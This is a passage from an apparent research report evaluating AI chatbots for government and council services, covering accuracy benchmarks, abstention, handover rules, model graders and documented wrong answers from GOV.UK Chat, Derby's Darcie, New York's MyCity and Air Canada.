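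These models lacked some of the answers, so it would be useful to know whether they abstained on the queries they would have got wrong. Majithia and colleagues don't report this. They remove abstentions before scoring, and the abstention rate would be the same for a model that declined 1% of questions at random as for one that declined the 1% it knew least about.

Abstaining at these rates could not have helped much, even if every abstention had withheld a bad reply. If 15% of ChatGPT 5.2's replies were nearly worthless, as in the illustration, abstaining on 0.2% of questions would have withheld at most one bad reply in 75. A fairer test would record the model's confidence in every answer and plot a risk–coverage curve.

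### CIVI

In *CIVI*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models access to web search, which is closer to how people use AI assistants. Their 4,097 questions cover public safety, economic affairs, health and social protection. The questions come from 576 official pages in Canada, the United States and Australia, spread evenly across federal, state or provincial, and local government. A language model wrote the questions, and two researchers checked every one against its page.

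Each CIVI question has eight options, and any number may be right. One question is how a person can get a criminal record check in Australia. Two options are right, applying through an accredited body and applying through the police, and a model that picks only one gets no credit. This marking is harsh, since either one would get someone a record check. The models had no "don't know" option, so CIVI gives no abstention rate.

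Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 78.3%. Five volunteers with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7% on a sample of 150 questions, while Gemini scored 77.3% on the same sample. The volunteers came from the researchers' own networks and did not have callers waiting.

The 15-point gap can still go into the cost rule. If contact centre staff did as well as the volunteers, and the assistant as well as Gemini, handing over every such question would be cheaper than letting the assistant answer whenever a wrong answer cost more than about 6.5 times as much as a handover. If a handover cost £5, that threshold would be about £33. Using a good confidence signal to choose which questions to hand over would do better than treating them all the same way.

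### The fall in accuracy on local questions

The ten models averaged 65.6% accuracy on federal questions, 62.6% on state or provincial ones and 56.7% on local ones. Average accuracy varied less by country, from 59.1% to 63.4%.

The fall in accuracy varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 22.5 points between federal and local questions, while GPT-5.4 gained 1.9. Across the ten models, accuracy spanned 26 points on federal questions and 38 on local ones. Accuracy on national questions therefore does little to predict which model will do best for a council.

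Liu and colleagues suggest that models see fewer local pages in training. They also suggest that the GPT models stayed accurate because they searched more often for local questions. GPT-5.4 searched for 93% of local questions and 40% of federal ones. But Claude Haiku 4.5 searched for nearly every question at every level and had the largest fall in accuracy, so frequent searching is not enough to prevent one. The questions also differ between levels, so some of the gap may come from harder local questions rather than missing knowledge.

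A British council can't reliably estimate its assistant's accuracy by subtracting nine points from the supplier's figure. The assistant usually searches a small set of pages about one place, so it is less likely to return another city's rules. But the model's training data probably included little about the district, so it has less to fall back on when the search fails.

### Whether models search when they need to

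A model that can search has to decide whether it already knows the answer. This resembles the decision to hand over, except that the help comes from a search engine. Liu and colleagues measure it with

Δskip = accuracy on questions answered without searching − accuracy on all questions with search switched off.

A positive value means that the model tends to skip search on questions that are easier for it. Skipping at random would give a value of zero.

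| Model | Accuracy | Searched, federal | Searched, local | Accuracy when it skipped search | Δskip, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.3% | 41% | 86% | 78.0% | +4.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 40% | 93% | 68.4% | +8.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 68.5% | 19% | 81% | 66.4% | +11.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.4% | 5% | 28% | 62.8% | −3.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 60.2% | 9% | 43% | 56.7% | +7.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.2% | 42% | 92% | 53.3% | +8.2 |
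| Mistral Large 3 | 55.3% | 57% | 90% | 44.9% | +12.9 |

The other three models searched for at least 99% of questions, which left too few skipped ones to judge.

Mistral Large 3 has the highest Δskip. With search switched off, it was right on 32.0% of all questions and on 44.9% of the quarter it chose to answer without searching. The questions it answered from memory were easier, but it still got more than half of them wrong. As a confidence signal, its choice to skip the search ordered questions better than chance, but its threshold for skipping was far too low.

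Δskip is a poor way to rank models. Gemini 3 Flash skipped search on 86.5% of questions, so those questions could not be much easier on average than the whole set. Models also skip search more often on federal questions, so part of a positive Δskip may reflect the level of government.

A council could apply the same subtraction to handovers. The invented assistant from the cost examples is right 81.6% of the time if it answers everything and 96% of the time on the 600 queries it should keep, a difference of 14.4 points. If it chose which queries to keep at random, the difference would be about zero. Staff would first have to run the handed-over queries through the assistant, as they would to count unnecessary handovers.

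### Where the wrong answers came from

Liu and colleagues also traced each wrong answer to a cause. They asked the model the question again with search switched off and the correct official page provided. If the answer was still wrong, they recorded a comprehension failure. If it was now right, they checked the log of the original attempt.

| Cause | What happened the first time | Share of failures |
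|---|---|---|
| Search bypass | The model didn't search | 34.5% |
| Retrieval failure | It searched but didn't find the right page | 37.6% |
| Grounding failure | It found the page and still answered wrongly | About a quarter |
| Comprehension failure | It was wrong even when given the page | 2.3% to 4.8%, depending on the model |

Search bypass and retrieval failure together account for 72.1% of failures on average, ranging from 48.9% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 92.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. In most failures, then, the model could have used the right page but never retrieved it.

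The split is approximate. The second attempt gives the model another chance and removes every distracting page, so some successes may be luck. A search that found the same fact on a different official page would also count as a retrieval failure.

An assistant that always searches the council's pages can't fail by skipping the search, but some questions that would have failed that way will fail at a later stage instead. Accuracy also depends on how the assistant searches. When Liu and colleagues ran one web search with the question's exact words and gave the model the top three results, average accuracy rose by less than 1 point compared with no search. Letting the models rephrase and search again raised it by 10 points. An assistant that searches only once, using the resident's own words, may miss much of the benefit.

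Comprehension failures are few, but better search can't fix them. In one case, GPT-5.4 had a page stating that secondary school pupils who need supervision qualify for a childcare subsidy if they are 13 or under, or aged 14 to 18 with a disability. It quoted the rule correctly but chose the option for all pupils aged 13 to 18 who need supervision. A check on whether the retrieved passages were sufficient would have passed that answer. Liu and colleagues suggest stronger reasoning or escalation to a human for such cases, but they did not test either.

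### GOV.UK Chat's pilots

GOV.UK Chat answers questions using guidance on GOV.UK, the British government's main website. The Government Digital Service, which runs the site, began testing the chatbot in 2023. The service reported in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) that experts found the early answers fell short of the accuracy required for the site. Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. These users are unlikely to ask for a human after a plausible wrong answer.

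Two public pilots followed. On the website, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions, and in the GOV.UK app, 641 people asked 2,670. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) sets out the results, which make this the fullest published account of a government pilot. A companion post, the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), lists six criteria for judging the assistant:

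- Groundedness: replies strictly follow the GOV.UK passages that the search returned.
- Relevance and answer rate: replies address the question and deal properly with questions outside the assistant's scope.
- Factual accuracy: GOV.UK sources confirm every fact.
- Factual completeness: replies include all the necessary details.
- Reliability: performance and answers stay consistent.
- Reputational safety: the system limits the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate text.

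None of the six criteria covers whether a question should have gone to a person. For example, a chatbot's reply to someone facing eviction could meet all six even though the chatbot should have handed the question over.

Automated tests run each new version against questions with known answers, and a language model judges the quality of its replies. Content designers and subject experts from several departments also grade the replies by reading logged conversations. Once a version is live, monitoring software flags possible problems for people to review.

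The assistant's accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest figures. Assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers they marked as inaccurate answered only part of the question. The Government Digital Service also says that the assistant outperforms widely used consumer assistants on government questions, but gives no scores for them.

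In the website pilot, some people got no answer because their questions were too ambiguous. The team then let the assistant ask clarifying questions, and it now answers 88% of questions within its scope. The earlier rate is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the clarifying questions helped.

Some pilot users wanted an adviser who could see their personal information. As of the March 2026 report, GOV.UK Chat could not hand them over to one. The team described this kind of handover as longer-term work.

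### What 90% and 88% would mean for 1,000 questions

Suppose people ask 1,000 questions that are all within scope, and the 90% applies to the answers they get.

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Accurate answer | 792 |
| Inaccurate or incomplete answer | 88 |
| No answer | 120 |

With no handover, the 120 people without an answer at least know that they have to look elsewhere. The 88 with a faulty answer may not realize they need to, although those whose answer covers only part of the question might notice that something is missing.

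This calculation depends on an assumption, because the Government Digital Service has not published the denominator of either percentage. The assistant answered only 880 of the 1,000 questions, so the 90% can't be a share of all 1,000 unless assessors also counted some refusals as accurate. The team scored 1,084 answers from the website pilot and reviewed 1,338 in-scope questions from the app, but doesn't say which percentage came from which set. The sampling error would be about 2 percentage points either way if the 90% came from 1,084 answers, and about 6 if it came from 100.

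The figures also leave out questions outside the scope. If 200 of the 1,000 were out of scope, the same percentages would give 634 accurate answers, 70 faulty ones and 96 unanswered questions, with no results for the other 200. Many of the people asking those 200 might want to speak to a person, for instance about their own tax record.

It is also impossible to tell how much of the rise from 76% to 90% came from better answers, because an assistant can raise its accuracy just by declining harder questions, as the invented assistant does when its coverage falls from 100% to 75%. GOV.UK Chat almost certainly improved, because the team changed the search, the instructions and the underlying model. To show by how much, the team would have to publish accuracy and answer rate together for each version.

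### Since the launch

GOV.UK Chat became available in the GOV.UK app in March 2026, and the government announced it publicly on 14 May. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports more than 7,800 users and 15,000 questions by then. It reports "the same level of performance" as in the recent pilot but gives no new percentages. A July update in *GOV.UK app* (Cummings, 2026) lists popular topics but gives no accuracy figures.

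Outside testers have been more cautious about the GOV.UK chatbot. In May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which campaigns on tax for people who can't afford advisers, asked it a series of common tax questions. The group's *New GOV.UK chatbot* warns that answers drawn only from official guidance are not always accurate or complete. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), based on the same tests, describes the tool as helpful for pointing people to guidance but possibly limited in accuracy.

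Refusals can also cause problems. Ruby Flanagan, a writer for the consumer group Which?, asked GOV.UK Chat how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate. It repeatedly declined to answer, told her to rephrase, and declined again when she did. GOV.UK Chat is designed not to give advice, but its refusals would have been much more useful if they had directed her to someone who could help.

Progress on handover has been slow. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) listed handover to departmental support as an area to explore, along with experiments in passing users to a department's own AI agent or service. Passing someone to a second AI agent would not strictly be a handover. Neither the launch post in May nor the July update announced a working handover. The launch post still described exploring how to support people who need to contact departments, and the update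 described exploring how AI could help them find the correct support.

The government nevertheless expects fewer calls. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports the technology department's claim that GOV.UK Chat could handle up to half the queries reaching some call centres. According to the press release *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), helplines will stay open for people who need them. However, users the assistant fails to help must find the number and explain their problem again.

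### Language models as graders

CitizenQuery-UK relies most heavily on a model for marking. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, splits the replies into claims and checks them. It was also one of the 11 models tested and came third, ahead of all four ChatGPT models. Majithia and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour its own replies. They checked 100 grading outputs and report strong agreement with human markers, but give no agreement rate.

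The grader probably accepts some claims that the expected answers do not contain. Claude 4.5 Haiku made an average of 16.6 more claims per reply than the expected answers contained, yet its median score was 0.92. If an expected answer has ten facts and a reply has 27 claims, at least 23 of those claims must count as supported for the reply to score 0.92. Ten facts could support 23 claims only if many of the claims repeated or subdivided the same points, but the human check found little overlap between claims. This inference is rough because it combines averages over thousands of replies, but it is a reason not to read 0.92 as 92% accuracy.

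CIVI uses Gemini 2.5 Flash for a much simpler task, extracting the option letters from each reply, and ordinary code then compares them with the correct ones. The researchers checked 100 of these extractions and found no mistakes, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%. However, CIVI can't test free text, and a resident who asks about a childcare subsidy doesn't see eight possible answers first.

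Experts and a model both mark GOV.UK Chat's answers, which is the best arrangement of the three. The published posts do not include how often the two agreed or how much of the 90% figure is based on each one's marks.

Grader errors can also hide progress. Suppose a grader passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. An assistant that is right 76% of the time would score 79%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 88.5%, so a gain of 14 points would look like 9. A council can correct for this if staff have marked a sample of the same answers. Let r be the share of answers that the grader passes, s the share of right answers it passes and f the share of wrong ones. The true accuracy is then

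(r − f) / (s − f).

For the second assistant this gives (0.885 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or 90%. The correction works only if s and f are stable. If a grader is strict on questions about bins and lenient on questions about housing benefit, each topic needs its own values of s and f.

Such corrections don't help if the grader and the assistant rely on the same outdated page, because the grader will mark last year's council tax charge as accurate. Someone checking against the current charges would catch the error.

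### Where the tests agree, and a council's own pages

| | CitizenQuery-UK | CIVI | GOV.UK Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of answers | Memory | Web search | GOV.UK guidance |
| Best or latest result | Mean F1@K of 0.87 | 78.3% exactly right | 90% rated accurate |
| Unanswered questions | 0% to 1.6% | No option to abstain | 12% of in-scope questions |
| Handover | Not tested | Not tested | Not available |

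The accuracy figures use different scales, so they can't be used to rank the systems. In all the tests, most answers were good, but a sizeable minority were wrong or incomplete. Chatbots often had trouble when the answer depended on a condition, such as a charity's legal form or a child's age, or when the question was ambiguous. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found something similar. Full Fact's staff, rather than a model, marked several chatbots' repeated responses to 22 questions, and found that some presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

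None of the tests uses a British council's own pages. CitizenQuery-UK's expected answer to a question about pest control in Wales is to contact the local council, which is reasonable for gov.uk but useless from the council's own assistant. CIVI includes local government, but its experts chose the most substantive pages they could find, and many council pages are thinner or older. GOV.UK Chat draws on central guidance that professional content designers maintain.

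Councils often lack the material to run their own tests. Tennison (2026), in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, writes that language models are especially hard to evaluate when public bodies have no collection of queries that staff answered well. Majithia and colleagues partly address this with a software package that creates questions and answers from any government website. But the answers to those questions would again all be on the website, so the council would learn little about abstention.

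A council could test whether its assistant passes on the right queries by removing pages from a test copy. Suppose the council writes 200 questions and hides every page that answers 100 of them. If the assistant answers 90 of the questions it still has pages for, it has declined 10 that it might have handled. If it also answers 35 of the other 100, it should have passed those 35 to a human, and staff can read the replies to see what it made up.

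## Reported wrong answers and whether a handover rule would catch them

Test scores measure how often an assistant is wrong, but give little idea of how its mistakes look to users. Journalists, campaigners and one tribunal have described individual wrong answers in enough detail to suggest a cause. Most of these answers come from GOV.UK Chat, Derby City Council's assistant Darcie, New York City's MyCity chatbot for business owners, and the chatbot on Air Canada's website.

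A case report can show that a failure happens, and sometimes how, but not how often, because testers choose their questions and tend to publish the worst answers. None of these reports gives the assistant's confidence score, so the third column of this table is a judgement based on how each error seems to have arisen.

| Kind of error | Reported case | Would low confidence have caught it? | What else might have |
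|---|---|---|---|
| Condition left out | GOV.UK Chat on tax-free childcare | Probably not | A clarifying question |
| Advice contrary to law | MyCity on tips and housing vouchers | Perhaps | A fixed rule for legal rights |
| Rule from the wrong year or place | MyCity on rubbish bags and compost | Not if an old page was the source | A review date on every page |
| False premise accepted | MyCity on rat-bitten cheese | Perhaps | A check that a page supports the answer |
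| Misheard caller | Darcie and a Derbyshire accent | Sometimes | A handover after two failed attempts |
| Wrong service | Darcie on child abuse | Probably not | A fixed safeguarding rule |
| Promise the body won't honour | Air Canada on bereavement fares | Unknown | A comparison with the policy page |

### A condition left out

In May 2026 Dan Neidle, the founder of Tax Policy Associates, put a series of questions to GOV.UK Chat, and The Times published them. According to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*, he asked whether a £1,000 pay rise from £99,000 would affect his eligibility for tax-free childcare. The chatbot replied that he would still be eligible because "the scheme does not have an upper income limit". In fact, each parent must earn no more than £100,000 a year, according to HMRC's press release *570,000 families avoid the Halloween chills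 by using Tax-Free Childcare*.

Accounts of the reply differ. Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*, a consultancy's analysis, paraphrases it as saying that no upper limit affected someone at that level. That would be a much smaller error, since a rise to exactly £100,000 does not exceed the limit. Even in LBC's version, the chatbot's conclusion could be right and only its reason false, but a parent who believed the reason might accept another rise and lose the childcare. The analysis adds that the limit applies to expected adjusted net income, which can differ from salary. The chatbot therefore needed to ask a question before giving a firm answer.

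The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group found the same fault when it asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to give back the winter fuel payment. The chatbot said no, but the charge depends on total taxable income, and another £3,000 from savings or rent would put the pensioner over the £35,000 threshold. Later in its reply, the chatbot suggested checking the threshold. Someone reading on a screen might get that far, but a caller to a phone assistant may hang up after hearing "no". In a third case, the chatbot said that giving a house to a sister would not incur capital gains tax, without explaining that the tax system generally treats a gift as a sale at market value.

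A confidence threshold would probably have missed all three. If the search returned a page that described a scheme but not its income limit, the chatbot would give consistent answers when asked repeatedly, and the page would appear to contain enough information.

Sometimes the source material is incomplete. Tax Adviser notes that GOV.UK Chat does not draw on HMRC's manuals, which contain more detailed guidance. In other cases the chatbot has the material and doesn't use it. Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* describes a question about tax on rental income. The reply omitted new reporting rules that had applied since April 2026 to landlords earning more than £50,000. When the tester asked about those rules by name, the chatbot explained them in detail, including thresholds and dates. A council can easily check whether an omission comes from its pages or its assistant by asking a narrower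 follow-up question like this.

The government says the chatbot offers information, not advice. Ian Murray, then minister for digital government, told The Times that it had been "tested to essentially destruction" and was much more accurate than "the human context". He did not address the childcare answer in the reported remarks. A human adviser who gets a question about a £99,000 salary can ask about pension contributions or other income, and a comparison of single answers leaves out these follow-up questions.

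A council could write a rule for these cases. If a resident asks about eligibility and mentions an income, savings or an age, the assistant would have to ask for the other details the scheme depends on. It would have to hand over if the resident can't supply them or if a figure is close to a limit. The rule would cause some unnecessary handovers, but only on questions where a wrong answer can cost hundreds of pounds.

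### Advice contrary to law

New York launched the MyCity chatbot in October 2023. In *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use*, the NYC Mayor's Office promised business owners "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, tested the chatbot in March 2024. Its article *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reported that, according to the chatbot, bosses could take workers' tips and landlords could turn away tenants because of their source of income. Both are illegal in the city, with rare exceptions for landlords.

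In further tests by the Associated Press a few days later, the chatbot wrongly suggested that an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment or for not disclosing a pregnancy (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City’s AI chatbot*).

At least one of these errors contradicted the city's own website. Quartz, a business news site, pointed out that the website described discrimination over a lawful source of income, including rental assistance, as illegal since 2008. The reports don't establish whether that page was among the 2,000 or whether the chatbot retrieved it. Failure to find the right page caused most failures in CIVI and may have caused this one.

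Repeated sampling might have caught some of MyCity's errors. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) describes a tenants' lawyer who asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if the landlord doesn't make repairs, and got a firm no. Reporters then asked the same question twice in the same words and got two replies drastically different from his. Variation like that could have triggered a handover. But the reporters suspected that the city was changing the system at the time, in which case the variation isn't evidence that the model was uncertain.

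A fixed rule would be more dependable. A city can list the subjects on which a wrong answer could lead someone to break the law, such as dismissal, discrimination and wages, and send those questions to staff. But business owners have good reason to ask about those subjects, so the rule would remove much of the chatbot's purpose. Alternatively, staff could write the chatbot's replies on those subjects, as Barnet and Lichfield do. Offenhartz reports that Los Angeles closely curated the content of its chatbots, which did not use large language models.

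New York kept the chatbot online while working to fix it. Mayor Eric Adams said his team would fix the problems, and Microsoft, which supplied the underlying AI, said it was working with city staff to keep answers accurate and grounded in official documents. The city also added a stronger warning to the page, telling users not to treat responses as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes, so the warning on the page evidently had no effect on the model's answer. Questions about the chatbot itself need a fixed reply.

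The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city improved some answers and also appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer, which amounts to more abstention. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February.

### A rule from the wrong year or place

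MyCity told the Associated Press that businesses could put their rubbish out in black bags and did not have to compost, which contradicted two of the city's signature waste initiatives. It also said that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. Outdated rules are a plausible explanation for both errors, but nobody has traced either answer to a page. Checking answers against the retrieved passages might catch an error that came from the model's training, but not one that came from an old page.

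HMRC did trace an error of this type, in public AI tools rather than a government assistant. Rees reports in *UK tax authority plans digital ambassadors to counter AI misinformation* that search engines and AI summaries were giving businesses wrong deadlines for value-added tax. HMRC found that the error began on one website. Other sites copied it, it spread on social media, and AI tools picked it up. Several sources then seemed to confirm the wrong date, although it had come from a single website.

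The same thing can happen on a much smaller scale within one council. If last year's charge for garden waste appears on a service page, in a leaflet and in a committee report, and only the service page is updated in April, the assistant may find two documents with the old charge and one with the new, and its confidence in the old charge could be high. A better rule would be based on the documents' dates rather than on how many of them agree. Each page that contains a charge or deadline would have a review date, and after that date the assistant would stop using the page and hand over questions that depend on it.

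Location errors are easier to prevent. The mix-up Full Fact found between British nations can also happen between councils within a county, because in many parts of England the district council collects the bins while the county council runs social care. The chatbot can settle most such questions without a handover by asking for a postcode.

### A false premise

Reporters at the Associated Press asked MyCity whether a restaurant could serve cheese that a rodent had nibbled. The chatbot answered yes, and recommended assessing the extent of the damage and informing customers. The question suggested, without assuming, that this might be allowed. The reply agreed and made up sensible-sounding conditions for something no restaurant should do.

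Models in AbstentionBench often failed to abstain when they should have, so checking the answer against its source might work better here than relying on the model's own confidence. City pages are unlikely to permit rat-bitten cheese, so a second model asked to find support for the "yes" would probably find none. The Government Digital Service found in its first GOV.UK Chat experiment that invented answers mostly followed ambiguous or inappropriate queries, which suggests that unusual questions deserve an extra check. Checking every question would slow the chatbot down, and the service already considered the average of 10.7 seconds per answer in its later pilots longer than ideal.

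False premises in questions to a council are more likely to sound ordinary. "When will I get my refund for the missed bin collection?" assumes that the council gives refunds for missed collections. If it doesn't, an assistant that replies "within 28 days" has invented both the refund and the deadline.

### A misheard caller

After Derby upgraded Darcie, BBC Radio Derby rang it. The BBC's *Council AI helper struggling to grasp local dialect* reports that Darcie several times misunderstood the station's breakfast presenter, Becky Measures, who has a strong Derbyshire accent. At a council meeting, councillor Hardyal Dhindsa mentioned trouble with local words such as "mardy" (moaning) and "duck" (a term of affection). He said the council would teach Darcie Derby phrases, and that face-to-face help and human telephone support remained available.

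The report doesn't establish whether the recogniser transcribed the wrong words or the next model failed to interpret the right ones. A low recognition score could have prompted Darcie to ask again, but recognisers can also give wrong words a high score. A rule that transfers the caller after two failed attempts doesn't depend on the score, but the system must be able to detect a failed attempt, for example because the caller says so or repeats the request.

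A journalist's phone call can't show how many callers have this problem. The council could find out by asking 20 local people with different accents to read the same 50 questions to Darcie. An average success rate for all callers wouldn't show whether one group needs far more attempts than another.

### The wrong service

The most serious British case also comes from Derby. In February 2024 Derby News, a local site critical of the council, published *Council’s Darcie/Ali digital talker “deflects” 42% of callers with questionable answers*. At the time, Darcie matched questions to short replies written by council officers. The site tested it with "I want to report an abused child".

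Apart from advice to ring the police, little in the reply was useful. It gave the main number of Derby Homes, which manages council housing and does not deal with child abuse. It told the caller to choose option 4, which Derby News says did not exist. The link at the bottom led to a page about safeguarding vulnerable adults. When the tester said the answer had not helped, Darcie explained how the repairs team logs reports. The article includes no response from the council.

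The site also asked Darcie how to claim housing benefit in temporary accommodation. Darcie could find no suitable answer and referred the question to a human adviser, so its handover rule evidently worked when it found nothing. It did not hand over the child abuse question because it had found an answer, although a bad one.

A higher threshold might not have prevented this error. If the match was weak because Darcie failed to distinguish a child from a vulnerable adult, a higher threshold would have helped. But officers may have written a reply for this question and put the wrong number and link in it. Darcie could then have matched the question perfectly and still sent the caller to the housing office.

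A fixed rule should put any caller who uses both "abused" and "child" in a sentence straight through to the children's social care team, or to the emergency duty team out of hours. Staff should ring each number regularly to check that it works. Derby now says that Darcie passes on callers who need immediate help, so the service may handle this question properly today, but no published test confirms it.

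Derby News also tried a question like the council tax caller's in the earlier examples. "I have a problem paying my Council Tax" produced a reply about support, discounts and exemptions. Asking to pay over a longer period produced a link on how to pay. When the tester said this was unhelpful, Darcie replied about housing benefit. Only "How do I set up a payment plan" led to the right page, so a resident would need to know already that a payment plan was the answer. A handover rule based on failure would have worked here, because it would have transferred the tester to a human as soon as they said the link was unhelpful.

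### A promise the body will not honour

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt used Air Canada's website to look for a flight to Toronto. The airline's chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page where the airline said the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt booked at full price, applied within the 90 days and was refused.

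According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The airline argued before the tribunal, which hears small claims, that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot.

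Moffatt won for negligent misrepresentation, which required a duty of care, a misleading statement, a lack of reasonable care in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Rivers saw no reason for a customer to have to check one part of the website against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so the cause of the error is unknown. If staff wrote the reply, the chatbot's confidence score would have been irrelevant. Whether staff or the chatbot wrote it, automatically comparing the reply with the page it linked to could have found the contradiction before any customer did.

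Talking to staff did not solve the problem either. Moffatt rang the airline on the day of the first booking to ask how large the discount would be, and an employee gave an approximate fare. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned whether customers could apply after travelling. The employee had no obvious reason to do so, since Moffatt already had the chatbot's answer and was asking about something else. Staff can correct a chatbot's earlier wrong answer only if they can see it, which is an argument for passing them the transcript along with the caller.

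The ruling's reach is limited. It does not bind British courts, and Business Law Today acknowledges that it is not a court decision. Rivers also based the duty of care on the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer, which differs from a council's relationship with a resident asking about council tax.

*About GOV.UK Chat* warns users that AI tools can confidently provide false information and advises them to check the linked pages. Which? explains that people who act on a wrong answer from the chatbot still owe the tax and may face a penalty. HMRC may be bound by its incorrect advice only if it was reasonable to rely on it and enforcing the law would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. Which? thinks the repeated warnings make a claim on these grounds unlikely to succeed. If so, the resident bears most of the cost of an error, and the public body has less financial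 reason to hand queries to a human.

### Why plausible errors go unreported

There are few documented cases of British council chatbots giving wrong answers, but this is weak evidence that they seldom make mistakes. Green (2026), in *Wigan Council launches AI assistant for adult social care*, raises questions about the reliability and oversight of a new council service, but these don't show that it made an error. No known decision by the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about English councils, concerns a council chatbot's wrong answer. Such decisions may exist, or residents may complain about a lost discount or a missed deadline without mentioning the chatbot that caused it.

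A resident has to doubt an answer before reporting it as wrong. Jevin West, who studies misinformation at the University of Washington, told the Associated Press that people give government a different level of trust. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* cites the second International AI Safety Report, which found that people follow wrong advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or trust the system over their own judgement. A feedback button is little help in these cases, because people still think the answer is right when they have the chance to press it.

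Some errors are never discovered. In the Open Data Institute's tests, one model wrongly said that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate required a court order. Another model invented a restriction on Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people bringing up a child whose parents have died. Someone who believes she doesn't qualify won't apply, so she never gets a refusal she could appeal against.

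Other errors are discovered after the chat records have been deleted. GOV.UK Chat keeps a user's conversation history for 90 days and its logs for 12 months. Someone who asked in May 2026 about tax on their 2026–27 income might not file the return until January 2028, 20 months later. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group advises users to take screenshots, and Moffatt's screenshot was central to the case against Air Canada. A phone caller has no such record unless the council keeps a recording of the call.

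The reports a council receives overrepresent absurd answers. Suppose an assistant gives 50 absurd answers and 900 plausible wrong ones in a year, and residents report 20% of the absurd ones but only 1% of the plausible ones. The council receives 10 reports of absurd answers and 9 of plausible ones. If it then prevents every absurd answer, reports fall by more than half, but the number of wrong answers falls by only about 5%.

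Correcting reported answers one at a time has the same weakness. After The Markup's first article, Adams said he had given the whole story to the team to fix, yet within days readers and the Associated Press found new errors by asking different questions. A council should keep every reported question and rerun it in several wordings after each update. It also needs staff to read a random sample of conversations that nobody complained about.

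## What live services report, and what the figures leave out

Councils that run assistants mostly report how many contacts never reached staff. Derby has published such figures since 2023, along with a definition and estimated savings, so it is a good case for working out what a deflection rate means.

### Derby's deflection rate

Derby put two assistants on its phone lines in May 2023, Darcie for the council and Ali for Derby Homes. According to *Transforming Using AI Technology*, a set of council slides by Andy Brammall, the director in charge, the business case relied on deflecting 21% of inbound contacts, and the actual rate was 43%.

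Brammall explained the term to councillors on 18 December 2023. Derby News quotes him as saying that a query counted if the AI could fully fulfil it or "divert them to another channel", such as the website. Derby City Council announced the same day that Darcie and Ali were "resolving 43% of customer queries automatically". Under Brammall's definition, a caller's query would count even if she was texted a link to a page that didn't help her, which would leave the query unresolved.

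| Date | Rate | How Derby described it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023, to councillors | 42% | Fulfilled, or diverted to another channel |
| December 2023, to the public | 43% | Resolved automatically |
| May 2025, both assistants since launch | 44% | Resolved without staff input |
| May 2025, Darcie since its upgrade | 57% | Responded to directly by Darcie |
| May 2026, Darcie | 54% | Answered without any input from staff |
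| May 2026, Ali | 44% | Answered without any input from staff |

The council may have tightened its definition since 2023, but it has not published a new one. The table therefore can't show whether Darcie improved. It is also unclear whether the 54% covers the latest year or all three years since the launch.

Derby News also objected that a deflected caller may have hung up, "none the wiser", and that the figures don't separate such callers from those who got an answer. The council's later wording supports this criticism. When Derby City Council reported the 57% in May 2025, it added that human advisers dealt with the rest. As in Renfrewshire, that leaves no separate group for callers who gave up, and most of them are probably counted in the 57%.

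The council's other evidence is feedback left on its website. In May 2026 Derby City Council reported that 77% of residents who left feedback about Darcie there were positive, but it did not publish how many people that was. The figure excludes all phone callers, including those whose accents Darcie misheard. In the first six months the assistants took about 450,000 questions by phone and 32,000 on the website, so if the balance is still similar, the feedback covers only a small part of the service.

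Rayo's *AI used to fill 100 vacant jobs and save Derby City Council* reports that councillors had heard complaints from residents who struggled to get through to the council. Brammall's slides list "resilience to low volume, high noise resistance" among the factors behind the programme's progress. The phrase presumably refers to a few loud objectors. Complaints may well have been few, but that would not show that the answers were correct, because residents seldom report wrong answers that sound plausible.

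### The 84% figure

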